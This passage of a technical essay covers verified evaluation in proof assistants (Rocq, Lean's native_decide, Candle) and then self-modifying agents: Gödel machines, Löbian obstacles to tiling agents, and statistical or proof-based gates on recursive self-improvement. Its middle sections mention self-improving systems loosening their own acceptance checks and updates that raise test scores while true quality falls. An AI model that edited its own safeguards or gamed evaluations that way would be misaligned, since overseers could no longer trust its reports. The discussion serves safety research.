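Milawa has to replace its checker before it can run a verified procedure instead of checking a proof. In provers based on dependent type theory, such as Lean and Rocq (formerly called Coq), running programs is already part of the logic, so users can add verified procedures without changing the kernel. But the kernel has to include an evaluator, and developers have repeatedly enlarged the trusted base to make evaluation faster.

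### Statements that compute to the same thing

In these systems every expression has a type, such as "number" or "list", and statements are types too. A proof of A is an expression of type A. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, so detachment is applying that function to a proof of A. The kernel checks a proof of A by checking that it has type A.

The types are called dependent because they can contain values and programs. The statement 2 + 2 = 4, for example, contains a program for addition. The kernel handles such programs with the conversion rule:

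If t is a proof of A, and A and B compute to the same expression, then t is a proof of B.

Georges Gonthier, a researcher at Microsoft, explains in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* that Coq treats P(2 + 2) and P(4) as identical statements. The axiom that everything equals itself proves 4 = 4, so it also proves 2 + 2 = 4. Gonthier's 2008 article *Formal Proof—The Four-Color Theorem* points out that the proof contains no record of the calculation, so even a very long computation adds nothing to its size. However, an independent checker has to repeat the computation, so a two-line proof can take hours to check.

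### A proof that consists of running a checker

*Full reduction at full throttle* (Boespflug, Dénès and Grégoire, 2011) gives a small example. Rocq's library defines x < y through rules that count upwards, so an ordinary proof of 3 < 1000 starts from 3 < 4 and raises the right-hand side by one, 996 times. The alternative uses a program, here called `less`, which subtracts y from x + 1, stopping at 0, and returns "true" if the result is 0 and "false" otherwise.

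The user proves once that, for all x and y, less(x, y) = true ⇒ x < y. The proof of 3 < 1000 is then:

1. less(3, 1000) = true ⇒ 3 < 1000, from the correctness theorem.
2. true = true, because everything equals itself.
3. less(3, 1000) = true, from line 2 by the conversion rule.
4. 3 < 1000, by detachment from lines 1 and 3.

The kernel runs the program at line 3. The same four lines work for any two numbers, provided the first is smaller. If someone tries to prove 5 < 3 this way, less(5, 3) returns "false" and the kernel rejects line 3. If the program wrongly returned "true" for 3 and 3, the user could not have proved the correctness theorem.

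The letter-counting test also needs a function like Boyer and Moore's MEANING, which gives the value of a quoted formula. The user can then prove that a quoted formula is true whenever every letter in it occurs an even number of times. As with CANCEL, Löb's theorem does not prevent this proof.

The conversion rule is safe only if the programming language is restricted. If the language allowed unbounded loops, a user could write a "proof" that only calls itself and give it any statement as its type. Gonthier's version of Coq also had no side effects, exceptions, machine integers or fast arrays, which made efficient programs harder to write.

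### The four colour theorem

By the four colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 using computer programs, and four other mathematicians published a simpler proof in the 1990s that also used programs. Readers could check the text of these proofs but not the code. Gonthier argues that running the code again was little help because it would repeat any programming mistake.

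The later proof starts by assuming that some map needs five colours, and works with the smallest such map. It uses a list of 633 configurations, which are small groups of regions surrounded by a ring of neighbours. The first part of the proof shows that the smallest map must contain a configuration from the list. The second part shows that each configuration is "reducible", which means that the smallest map cannot contain it. The second part takes much more computation. 137 of the configurations have a ring of 14 regions, and a ring of that size gives about 20 million cases.

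In 2000 Gonthier set out to verify only the reducibility program, mainly to test Coq's speed. This went well, but the correctness proof would have been worthless if its definition of "reducible" had been wrong. He decided the only solution was to formalise the entire four colour theorem, and finished in 2005. Readers now need to check only about 230 lines, which define maps and real numbers, and can leave the other 60,000 or so to Coq.

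The reducibility part works like the small example. A program called check_reducible takes the description of a configuration and returns "true" or "false". A lemma states that if it returns "true", the configuration is reducible. The proof for one configuration with a ring of 14 has two steps, applying the lemma and observing that true = true, but Coq took an hour to check it.

Coq took three days to check the whole proof, whereas the C programs from the 1990s had taken three hours on the computers of their time. Gonthier partly made up for Coq's slowness with more sophisticated algorithms, based on a relative of binary decision diagrams. The C programs were kept simple so that reviewers could follow them, but Gonthier could use more complicated code because he had proved it correct.

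Gonthier thought he would probably not have finished without running programs in the kernel. This is stronger evidence for the practical value of reflection than any available to Harrison in 1995. An LCF-style prover could have run the same program by rewriting, but a hundredfold slowdown would have turned three days into ten months. The proof is still in use, and its maintainers released a new version in July 2026 (Rocq's *package coq-fourcolor* (2026)).

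### Rocq: a virtual machine, then a compiler

Coq originally ran programs by rewriting expressions piece by piece. Grégoire and Leroy (2002), in *A Compiled Implementation of Strong Reduction*, instead translated expressions into compact instructions for a virtual machine they adapted from OCaml's.

OCaml runs programs only on actual data, and it evaluates the body of a function only when the function is called. A proof checker sometimes needs to evaluate the body without actual data, for example to decide whether the function that takes x to x + (2 + 2) is the same as the one that takes x to x + 4. Grégoire and Leroy solve this by calling both functions with a placeholder for an unknown value. The machine reduces 2 + 2 to 4, can't simplify further, and returns "placeholder + 4" in both cases.

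The new system was 33 to 45 times faster than the old one on three groups of configurations from the four colour proof. It finished the largest group in 70 seconds, while the old system had run out of memory on it. Coq's standard library, whose proofs involve little computation, took 3% longer to check because of the time spent on translation.

The trusted base grew to include the virtual machine, which is a C program, and the code that translates expressions into instructions and results back into expressions. A faulty evaluator could make Coq inconsistent, so Grégoire used Coq to prove the design correct, in about 5,000 lines. The proof shows that whenever the logic's computation rules lead to a result, the machine reaches the same one. It doesn't show that every program in Coq's logic halts. If Coq is consistent, it cannot prove that, because the proof would imply Coq's own consistency.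 Grégoire's proof is also about a mathematical model of the machine, so a bug in the C code could still make Coq accept a false theorem.

Boespflug and colleagues went further by translating Coq's programs into OCaml and compiling them to machine code with the ordinary OCaml compiler. A user can now choose between the virtual machine, with the command vm_compute, and compiled code, with native_compute. These are some of their timings on a 64-bit computer:

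| Test | Original evaluator | Virtual machine | Compiled code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary decision diagrams | 4 min 53 s | 22 s | 11 s |
| Testing large numbers for primality | 10 min 10 s | 30 s | 8 s |
| Four colour reducibility | not tested | 3 h 7 min | 35 min |

Boespflug and colleagues acknowledge that the compiler's "entire code enters the trusted base", but add that Coq's users already trusted it, since it compiled Coq itself. This is only partly reassuring. Thousands of people test the compiled version of Coq every day, but native_compute gives the compiler a new program for each proof, and a rare compiler bug might affect only one of those programs. The method also represents an unknown value by creating an OCaml function and then changing the tag in memory that marks it as a function. OCaml's type system normally prevents this, and it works only as long as OCaml arranges functions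 in memory in the expected way.

### Lean: built-in arithmetic

Lean's logic defines the whole numbers as 0 and everything reached from it by repeatedly adding one, so 1,000 is a thousand nested "plus ones". This is convenient for proofs by induction but makes arithmetic very slow. In one of Grégoire and Leroy's tests, Coq's virtual machine took 14.2 seconds to calculate 9! with such numbers. Determining whether 9! is even took less than half a second, so most of the 14.2 seconds was spent writing out the answer as 362,880 nested "plus ones".

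The kernel of Lean 4, the current version, can store whole numbers in binary and has built-in operations for calculating with them. The advantage over nested "plus ones" grows with the size of the numbers. A computer can multiply two 100-digit numbers almost instantly in binary, but no computer could store even one of them as nested "plus ones".

In return, users have to trust that the built-in operations always agree with the definitions they replace, including in odd cases such as division by zero. Mario Carneiro, a logician who works on Lean, is cautious about such additions. Nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, but in *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) writes that some "crept in" when the developers extended the kernel with big-number arithmetic and other features for speed. He responded by writing an independent checker in Lean, which takes 20% to 50% longer than the official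 kernel and which he is also trying to verify. More soundness bugs in the official kernel came to light in 2026.

### Lean: native_decide

Lean's "decide" tactic proves statements such as 3 < 1000 by having the kernel run a decision procedure. The native_decide tactic compiles the procedure and runs the machine code instead. In tests by Boespflug and colleagues, compiled code was 26 and 72 times faster than Coq's original evaluator. That evaluator worked roughly as Lean's kernel does, so the gain in Lean may well be similar.

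Until early 2026, native_decide relied on a general axiom, Lean.ofReduceBool, that in effect makes any "true" or "false" returned by compiled code count as correct. The kernel itself called the compiled code. Breitner (2026) announced in *Heads up* that the tactic now runs the program before the kernel checks the proof. If the answer is "true", the tactic adds a new axiom stating that this particular program returns "true", and the kernel checks the rest of the proof as usual.

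Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem. Breitner shows how the list changes for a test theorem called bv_axiomCheck:

- **Before:** propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound, Lean.ofReduceBool, Lean.trustCompiler
- **After:** propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound, bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5

The first three are standard axioms of Lean's logic, and the Lean manual recommends checking that a theorem depends on no others. This advice matters more after the change because the new axioms each have their own name, so a script that looks only for Lean.trustCompiler, the old sign of compiled code, will miss them.

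The kernel no longer needs the compiler, so an independent checker can confirm everything in the proof except the added axiom. Anyone who doubts the axiom can see exactly which result it asserts and try to calculate it another way. But a theorem proved with native_decide is no more certain than before, because a compiler bug can still produce a false axiom.

Users can also introduce errors, because Lean lets them tell the compiler to substitute one piece of code for another, for example to replace a slow function with a fast one written in C. Carneiro (2025), in *ofReduceBool and all that*, objected that native_decide therefore means trusting "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler". If a user told the compiler to replace the program less with one that always returns "true", native_decide would add the axiom less(5, 3) = true. The kernel can calculate from the definition that less(5,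 3) is "false", so the system would be inconsistent. Breitner's change makes such an axiom easier to spot but doesn't prevent it.

The bv_decide tactic, which the test theorem uses, shows why people accept these risks. It proves statements about bit-vectors, the kind of problem on which HOL4 often ran out of time when checking Z3's proofs. An outside solver finds a certificate, and Lean runs a compiled program to check it. Users have to trust this compiled checker but not the solver.

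### Candle: an evaluator with a soundness proof

Higher-order logic has no conversion rule, so to show that the numbers in the list 5, 9, 1 add up to 15, HOL Light has to match each part of the expression against a definition, then add the numbers digit by digit using theorems. Candle is a version of HOL Light written in CakeML, a dialect of ML with a verified compiler. Its developers proved in HOL4 that it produces only theorems that follow from the rules of higher-order logic, and that those rules are sound, given an extra assumption about sets. They could therefore enlarge the kernel without asking users to take the new code on trust.

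Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast, Verified Computation for HOL ITPs*, describe a new kernel rule for evaluating expressions. It works as follows:

1. The user supplies an expression, along with theorems that define the functions in it and say how basic operations such as addition behave.
2. The kernel translates the expression into a simple form that uses only whole numbers and pairs.
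3. An interpreter evaluates it with CakeML's own integer arithmetic.
4. The kernel translates the result back and returns the theorem "expression = result".

The kernel requires theorems about addition because it starts without a definition of "+", and a user could define the symbol to mean something else.

Abrahamsson and colleagues proved that the primitive rules of higher-order logic can derive every equation the rule returns. This is the simulation test again, but HOL4 checks the proof instead of the system that gains the rule. Unlike a program in Rocq, the interpreter doesn't have to halt on every input, because it returns no theorem if it runs forever.

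They developed the rule in stages, beginning with a version that could only add two numbers. In the last stage, they replaced a slow interpreter with a faster one. They only had to prove that the two give the same results, much as Davis did for Milawa's fast rewriter.

The table compares Candle's rule with evaluation by primitive inferences in three other provers. The Game of Life simulates cells on a grid, here 100 by 100.

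| Task | Candle | HOL4 | HOL Light | Isabelle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorial of 1,024 | under 1 ms | 127 s | 17.6 s | 2,451 s |
| Factorial of 2,048 | 11 ms | 684 s | 86.1 s | not tested |
| Primes up to 2,048 | 9 ms | 24.2 s | 83.4 s | 132 s |
| Reversing a list of 2,048 numbers 1,000 times | 0.1 s | 9.5 s | 4,203 s | 791 s |
| Game of Life, 1,000 steps | 8.0 s | 568 s | 14,623 s | 1,466 s |

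Candle was about 70 times faster than HOL4 on the Game of Life and about 60,000 times faster on the larger factorial. The ML systems that run the provers may explain some of the difference, but they could hardly explain gaps this large. The table doesn't include Isabelle's much faster translation into ML, which the Kepler project used.

Harrison expected that primitive inference would usually be slower by only a constant factor, except in arithmetic. In these results, the gap is indeed largest for arithmetic. The Game of Life involves little arithmetic, and its factor of 70 is not far from the 40 he measured for binary decision diagrams.

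Abrahamsson and colleagues then copied the rule into HOL4's kernel. A separate program translates users' ordinary definitions into the form the rule needs and proves each translation correct, so the program itself does not have to be trusted. Running the main part of the CakeML compiler inside the logic took about 45 minutes instead of 14.5 hours. Running CakeML's type checker took less than a second instead of more than two hours, after a translation that took under two minutes.

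The soundness proof doesn't fully cover the copy in HOL4. The copy is written in Standard ML instead of CakeML, represents numbers differently and leaves out a counter that forces Candle's interpreter to stop eventually. Abrahamsson and colleagues consider the copy trustworthy because the changes are minor.

The arrangement is also slightly circular. The reason to trust HOL4's new rule is Candle's soundness proof, which HOL4 checks. Part of that proof involves running CakeML's type checker, which HOL4 now does with the new rule. A bug in the copied rule could therefore, in principle, affect the proof meant to justify it. Running the type checker with HOL4's older method, which uses only primitive inferences, avoids this problem but takes two hours longer.

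## The Gödel machine and tiling agents: self-modification by proof

A prover that accepts a false theorem misleads its users, but they still decide what to do about it, whereas an agent acts on its own conclusions. Some researchers have studied agents that rewrite their own software after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Löb's theorem causes more trouble for these agents than it did for Milawa, because they have to show that a successor's actions will turn out well, which takes more than showing that its proofs are valid.

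### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a machine that can rewrite any part of its software, including the part that searches for proofs. The machine has a single life, divided into time steps, and a utility formula, such as its total expected future reward. At the start, one program interacts with the environment while another, the proof searcher, looks for improvements. The machine's axioms describe how each hardware instruction changes its memory, what software it starts with and what its designers know about the environment. They also give the reward or penalty for each event, including the penalty for computing.

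The machine improves itself as follows:

1. The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. Each of them may also write a replacement for the machine's software.
2. The searcher looks for a proof of a "target theorem", which says that switching to the replacement at a certain time gives higher expected utility than continuing with the present software.
3. If it finds one early enough, it hands control to the replacement, which may overwrite the old software completely.

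The small programs can change a proof only through six instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule. Like ML's abstract type of theorems, this prevents any program from inserting an invalid step. One of the six instructions, which has no counterpart in LCF, turns the current contents of part of the memory into a theorem, so the machine can run a program and use the result without deriving it.

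"Continuing with the present software" includes adopting any better replacement the searcher might find later. A target theorem therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal. The comparison also covers all the later rewrites the new software might make, since they affect utility. In one of his examples, a robot with an empty fridge realises at 8 p.m. that the shops close at 8.30. It doesn't have time to work out the best route, but it may be able to prove that leaving now is better than carrying on with its present software.

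Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they also need to be true. A consistent set of axioms could include the claim that the shops close at 9 when they actually close earlier, and a robot using those axioms could then prove that it should stay at home longer.

The search would also be extremely slow at first. Schmidhuber's method gives longer proof-writing programs a smaller share of the time. If there are ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets one part in 10²⁰. He expected the machine to speed up its own searcher, but it would have to use the slow searcher to find the proof for that rewrite. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody had a feasible way to build such a machine until agents based on large language models appeared, and those agents work without the proofs.

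Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove. People might still approve a rewrite that the machine has to reject, because those who believe its axioms will also believe that the axioms are consistent, which the machine cannot prove from them. Schmidhuber's claim that without a proof "humans cannot do much either" overlooks this difference.

### What one agent has to prove about the next

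Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this problem in a simpler setting. They called their agents "tiling" because each one builds a successor of similar design, like a tile repeated across a floor.

Suppose an agent runs a greenhouse, and its goal G is that the plants survive the winter. It takes an action only if its theory proves b ⇒ G, where b is the statement that the action happens. The agent is considering handing control to a faster successor that follows the same rule. If it could predict that the successor would set the heater to 15 degrees, it could check that choice itself. But the purpose of building a faster successor is to find plans the first agent hasn't thought of. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required agents to be able to approve successors whose actions they can't predict. They called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

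Let New(S) mean that the successor accepts a proof of S. The first agent would like to argue as follows about any action b that the successor might take:

1. b ⇒ New(b ⇒ G), because the successor's code allows only actions that pass this check.
2. New(b ⇒ G) ⇒ (b ⇒ G), because what the successor proves is true.
3. b ⇒ G, from lines 1 and 2.

If the successor always takes one of its available actions, line 3 shows that the goal is safe whichever action it takes. But line 2 is what the soundness test requires. If both agents use the same theory, then by Löb's theorem the theory proves line 2 only when it already proves b ⇒ G. The first agent would need this for every b, even switching off the heater in January, and a theory that proves every action good is useless for choosing between them. This is the Löbian obstacle for agents, and it applies even if the successor is an exact copy.

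*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that delegating to another agent is more demanding than endorsing a single one of its judgements, because the delegating agent has to affirm in advance every judgement the other might make. The paper suggests that one solution might be to restrict which parts of its code a machine may rewrite, which is how LCF avoids the problem.

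The obstacle also arises when agents compare expected utilities. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent with a safe default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever but untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent follows a suggestion only if it comes with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. To approve a successor of the same design, the agent has to prove two things:

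- The successor's default is at least as good as its own.
- Whatever the successor observes, it will do at least as well as its default.

The second of these requires the same trust as line 2 above. If the theory could justify that trust on its own, then by Löb's theorem it would prove that no possible action is worse than the successor's default.

In this framework, a Gödel machine is an agent whose default is to remain a Gödel machine. Fallenstein and Soares argue that it therefore meets the obstacle in two ways. It can't prove that another Gödel machine with the same axioms is consistent, so it can't justify becoming one. It also has trouble proving that any rewrite is better than staying as it is, because it can't rule out that its own axioms are inconsistent. If they were, its present software might later use the inconsistency to justify a rewrite that happens to be the best one possible.

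This doesn't rule out every target theorem. Over a short period, the machine can calculate what its present software will do, just as any system can check a particular proof. The hungry robot might show this way that it won't leave home before 8.30 unless it switches. Rewrites are harder to justify when their benefits come only through long stretches of future reasoning, and those are the rewrites that would make a machine much more capable. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem is still correct, but it covers only rewrites that the machine proves good, so it would also be true of a machine that never rewrote itself.

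### The procrastination paradox

Adding an axiom that lets the agent trust its successors would be an unsafe way around this obstacle, because Löb's theorem implies that the resulting theory would prove every statement the axiom covers. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the harm with an example that uses no formal logic.

An agent wants somebody to press a button, and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it does nothing, its future self will either press the button or have a sound argument that somebody will press it later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it does nothing. The agent reasons the same way at every later step, so nobody ever presses the button.

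An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, does press the button, because it can't prove that its future self's arguments are sound and so can't justify waiting. Here the Löbian obstacle prevents endless delay, and any repair has to let the agent trust a good successor without letting it put off the action forever.

### Trust that runs out

The simplest repair is the one described earlier for checkers, where each successor has one fewer reflection schema than its parent. T₀ is ZFC, T₁ is T₀ plus axioms that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same axioms about T₁, and so on. These theories are all consistent if a certain very large set exists, a common assumption in set theory.

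Suppose the greenhouse agent starts with T₂:

- The T₂ agent can build a successor that uses T₁. Line 2 of the argument is now "if T₁ proves b ⇒ G, then b ⇒ G", which is an axiom of T₂.
- The T₁ agent can build a successor that uses T₀, for the same reason.
- The T₀ agent can still adjust the heater. It can also install a thermostat, whose behaviour it can check directly. But it has no axiom that lets it trust another agent that acts on proofs in ZFC, so the chain ends.

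The T₂ agent doesn't have to examine the whole chain before it starts. Building the T₀ agent is one of the actions the T₁ agent might take, and the T₁ agent will have proved that this action leads to G.

The theorems lost at each replacement can matter to an agent. For example, the T₁ agent, unlike the T₀ agent, can prove that a program searching for a contradiction in ZFC will run forever, so it could approve a plan that depends on this.

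Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that starts with T₇ and can rewrite itself only seven times. A larger starting number allows more rewrites, but they still run out. They also run out if the agent starts at one of Turing's infinite stages, because every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, though the agent can then put off deciding how many rewrites it will have.

### An endless sequence of theories

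Benja Fallenstein showed in 2013 that the chain need not end if each theory proves the next sound for only some kinds of statement. There is an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each proves that any statement of the form "every number passes this mechanical test" is true if the next theory proves it. An agent always has a next theory to move to, so it can keep rewriting itself indefinitely.

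This sounds as if it should contradict Gödel's theorem. One construction that shows why it doesn't uses a kind of countdown. Let C(n) say that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, and define:

Tₙ = Peano arithmetic + "if C(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent"

The diagonal lemma makes the definition legitimate, even though it defines each theory by reference to the next. If ZFC is consistent, C(n) is true for every n. Each Tₙ can prove C(n) by calculation, so it proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

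If ZFC is consistent, so are all of these theories. To see why, first suppose ZFC contained a contradiction, and let N be the smallest code number for one. The extra axiom of T_N would then add nothing, so T_N would be ordinary Peano arithmetic. The theory before it would add that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and so on back to T₀, which would be the top of an ordinary finite tower. ZFC can carry out this argument, so it proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent". Now suppose T₀ were inconsistent. ZFC could prove that by checking the contradiction, and would then have proved its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem if ZFC is consistent. The same argument works for every Tₙ.

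Knowing that the next theory is consistent is enough for some safety properties because, as explained earlier, a consistent theory of this kind never wrongly proves that a program cannot fail. But an agent still can't trust its successor about everything. If it can predict its environment by calculation, it can trust its successor about "At every time t, the plants are alive", but not about "At some time, somebody presses the button". Giving each theory the full reflection schema for the next would cover more goals, but each theory, though still consistent, would then prove that the countdown ends, and therefore that ZFC is inconsistent.

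Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that maximise reward, provided that later rewards count for less and the total is finite. The agent can then compare two plans by looking at their first n steps and allowing for the largest reward that could still follow. "Plan A is at least as good as plan B" then becomes the statement that every number n passes a test.

### Parametric polymorphism

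Fallenstein also found a way for every agent in the chain to use the same theory. The method is called parametric polymorphism, a programming term for a function that works the same way for every type of data. In Fallenstein's method, a single proof works for every whole number.

Let κ be a new symbol for an unspecified whole number. The theory P consists of Peano arithmetic and, for each formula φ, the axiom:

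If κ > 0 and P proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

So the new axioms let P infer that its own theorems are true, but only with κ reduced by one. Everything P proves about κ is true of every whole number. If κ is 0, the new axioms hold trivially, so the theorems of P are true. If κ is 1, the axioms require only that the theorems of P are true when κ is 0, which we have just shown. The same argument takes us from 1 to 2, and so on.

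The greenhouse agent now looks for proofs in P that an action keeps the plants alive for κ days. Suppose it wants to hand over tomorrow to a successor that does the same:

1. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.
2. Otherwise, the successor will act only if P proves that its action keeps the plants alive for κ days from tomorrow.
3. By the new axiom, the action keeps them alive for κ − 1 days from tomorrow.
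4. The first agent has made sure that they survive today, so they survive for κ days in all.

The successor can approve its own successor in the same way, because it also uses P. Since the proofs hold for every value of κ, the plants are safe for as long as the chain continues. An agent can't plan a disaster for day 1,000, because its proof would then fail for κ = 1,000.

The agents never prove that the plants will live forever. Only somebody who knows that the theorems of P hold for every number can draw that conclusion. The method also needs a goal that the agents can divide into days. "Somebody presses the button within κ days" is false when κ is 0, so P can't prove it about any action. The agents avoid the procrastination paradox only because they can't pursue such a goal at all. They can pursue a goal with a fixed deadline. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar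 implemented a related technique for self-replacing programs, using stronger assumptions about sets.

Other researchers have changed the logic of belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the usual logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about their own beliefs, and proposes two replacements that avoid this. To escape Löb's theorem, a logic must either bar agents from forming such sentences or drop at least one of the three derivability conditions.

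### Why the simulation test is not enough for an agent

Milawa replaced its checker ten times with the simulation test and needed none of these repairs. An agent can apply the test too. A successor that uses the same theory passes easily. With Old(S) for "the first agent's theory proves S", the argument now runs:

1. b ⇒ New(b ⇒ G), from the successor's code.
2. New(b ⇒ G) ⇒ Old(b ⇒ G), from the simulation test.
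3. b ⇒ Old(b ⇒ G), from lines 1 and 2.

The agent can prove that its successor will take only provably good actions. But its rule for acting requires it to prove that the actions *are* good, and Löb's theorem again blocks the step from one to the other, Old(b ⇒ G) ⇒ (b ⇒ G). Milawa's kernel takes this step outside the logic, and people justify it by arguing that the logic is sound.

The designers of an agent could do the same by giving it a special permission to adopt any successor that passes the simulation test. If they are right that the agent's theory is sound, every action such a successor takes will be good. But the permission has drawbacks that don't matter for a checker.

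The simulation test guarantees that successors won't act on bad proofs, but the agent also needs them to act. An agent that never does anything passes the test, just as a checker that rejects every proof does. A user can keep the old checker as a backup, but if an agent hands over to an idle successor, the plants freeze. An agent with the button could also keep itself unchanged at every step, passing the test each time and never pressing the button.

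The permission doesn't help the agent compare its options either. To choose between two successors, or between building a successor and spending the same money on a better heater, the agent has to estimate what each successor would achieve, which again requires reasoning about whether the successor's conclusions are true. A permission written for replacements also wouldn't cover a second agent that works alongside the first. Fallenstein and Soares wanted agents to treat future versions of themselves as an ordinary part of the world, so that the agents could consider changes like these with the same tools they use for any other action.

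### Replies based on probability

Many readers have suspected that the obstacle comes from demanding proof, which no real-world agent could insist on. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. If "the agent believes S" means that it gives S a probability of at least 99%, an agent may believe both A ⇒ B and A but give B a probability of only 98%. Belief in this sense fails the second derivability condition, which the proof of Löb's theorem uses repeatedly.

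Paul Christiano and three colleagues tried to get round Löb's theorem by designing a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. This removes the obstacle, but according to Fallenstein and Soares, the system suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. The button example needs only an agent that trusts its future self enough, whether that trust rests on proofs or probabilities.

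*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) later gave a positive result by proving tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. An agent "tiles" in the paper's sense if it never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agents follow updateless decision theory, which means they do what they would have wanted to commit themselves to before they knew which situation they would face.

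In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. A short proof then shows that for any plan involving self-modification, some plan without it is equally good. The two plans have the same outward behaviour, and the proof assumes that the outcome depends only on outward behaviour, which Demski and colleagues call a fairness assumption. They find this version unsatisfying because no realistic agent could plan everything in a single computation, and because there is no later self for the agent to trust.

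In another version, the agent chooses one response at a time, which can lead it into traps. Suppose it has to press a red or green button twice, without remembering its first choice. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to choose red the other time, it will choose red this time too. Such an agent would have a reason to modify itself, so the theorem has to assume that these traps don't occur. Demski and colleagues call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption", then try more detailed ones. They describe all their results as mathematical sketches.

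These theorems also give conditions under which an agent has no reason to change itself, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine searches for changes worth making. Under the fairness assumption, only outward behaviour counts, which excludes even the simplest kind of self-improvement. A successor that makes the same decisions with half the computing power counts as no better than the original.

Critics have also objected that engineers verify programs every day, even though no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. This is a good reply to the claim that Löb's theorem prevents all verified self-modification. An agent can replace its heater controller with a faster one after proving that the new one never lets the temperature fall below five degrees. The obstacle appears only when the new component will itself decide what to do by judging proofs, as a better planner or proof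 searcher might.

### Tests in place of proofs

The self-improving systems that people have built use tests. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a program that writes code and can modify its own. It tries out each change instead of looking for a proof that the change is useful, and it keeps an archive of the agents it has produced. Any agent in the archive can become the parent of a new one, so a disappointing change doesn't end the search. The program can't alter the procedure that chooses parents and maintains the archive.

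*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its whole line of descendants, as an approximation to Schmidhuber's ideal. Hyperagents make even the procedure for modifying agents editable. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a system of this kind may relax the standard for accepting changes. The paper says that any guarantee about the old procedure then needs checking again, and that nobody yet knows how well such guarantees survive long sequences of updates.

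Tests avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem, but their risk of error accumulates over many rewrites. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of ruining the agent, a million rewrites will ruin it with a probability of about 63%. This is why Yudkowsky and others wanted proofs. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits the total risk across all updates. If the limit is 5%, for example, the first update might be allowed 2.5%, the next 1.25% and so on. Each update needs statistical evidence strong enough to meet its own limit, so later updates need more and more evidence.

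*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) finds that such budgets severely limit a gate that classifies changes statistically. For the usual ways of dividing up the risk, the gate can't keep the total risk finite while accepting useful changes without limit. As its error rate falls, it must reject more good changes. If the gate verifies changes instead, the benefit can keep growing in proportion to the number of changes.

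*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that an agent trust its successor only approximately and for a limited period. Its claim that the Löbian obstacle forbids full certification of a successor is too strong. A T₇ agent can fully certify a T₆ agent, and parametric polymorphism lets an agent certify a successor that uses the same theory, for a suitable goal.

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on any gate, meaning a program that always halts and either accepts or rejects a proposed update. No gate can accept all the real improvements and nothing else, whether it relies on tests or proofs. For the proof, they count a program as good if it outputs 1, and suppose that the current one outputs 0. They then construct an update that runs the gate on its own code, and outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it.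 The gate therefore either accepts an update that is no improvement or rejects one that is.

This limit also applies to gates that make random choices, if they must be right at least two-thirds of the time on every update. It still applies when a gate only has to pick one improvement from a list that contains some. Moser and colleagues checked their main theorems in Lean.

The Gödel machine is compatible with this result. If its axioms are true, it never accepts a bad rewrite, though it will miss some good ones, as Schmidhuber already conceded. Moser and colleagues also show that a perfect gate is possible if "improvement" means a better score on tests of limited length and there are only finitely many proposals to try. But they construct a sequence of updates in which this score rises every time while the true quality falls. For instance, if every test lasts a minute, each new version might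 do slightly better in the first minute and worse from then on.

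## HOL reasoning about HOL: self-trust bought with an extra assumption

Davis and Myreen could prove Milawa sound in HOL4 because higher-order logic (HOL) is stronger than Milawa's logic. Proving HOL itself sound and consistent requires something stronger than HOL. A prover based on set theory would be strong enough, but several researchers have instead used HOL with an extra assumption about how large a collection can be. Under that assumption, HOL can prove its own rules consistent and can even infer S from "S is provable".

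### HOL Light verifies a model of its own core

In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, Harrison (2006) used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of its own 400-line kernel. He chose HOL Light for the proof because he knew it best, although Mizar, a prover based on set theory, was the more obvious choice.

His main practical worry was variable renaming, where earlier versions of HOL had contained mistakes. In HOL, two variables with the same name but different types are different variables. For example, a function might take a truth value x, ignore it, and return another variable, also named x, of type α. If a program replaces α with the type of truth values and renames nothing, the two variables become one, and the function now returns its input. HOL Light's code checks for such clashes, renames a variable when it finds one, and tries again.

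Harrison rewrote the kernel's functions as definitions in HOL, mostly line by line. He then interpreted each type as a set and each term as a member of its type's set, and proved that the ten primitive rules derive only true conclusions from true premises. Some formulas are false and therefore have no proof, so the logic is consistent.

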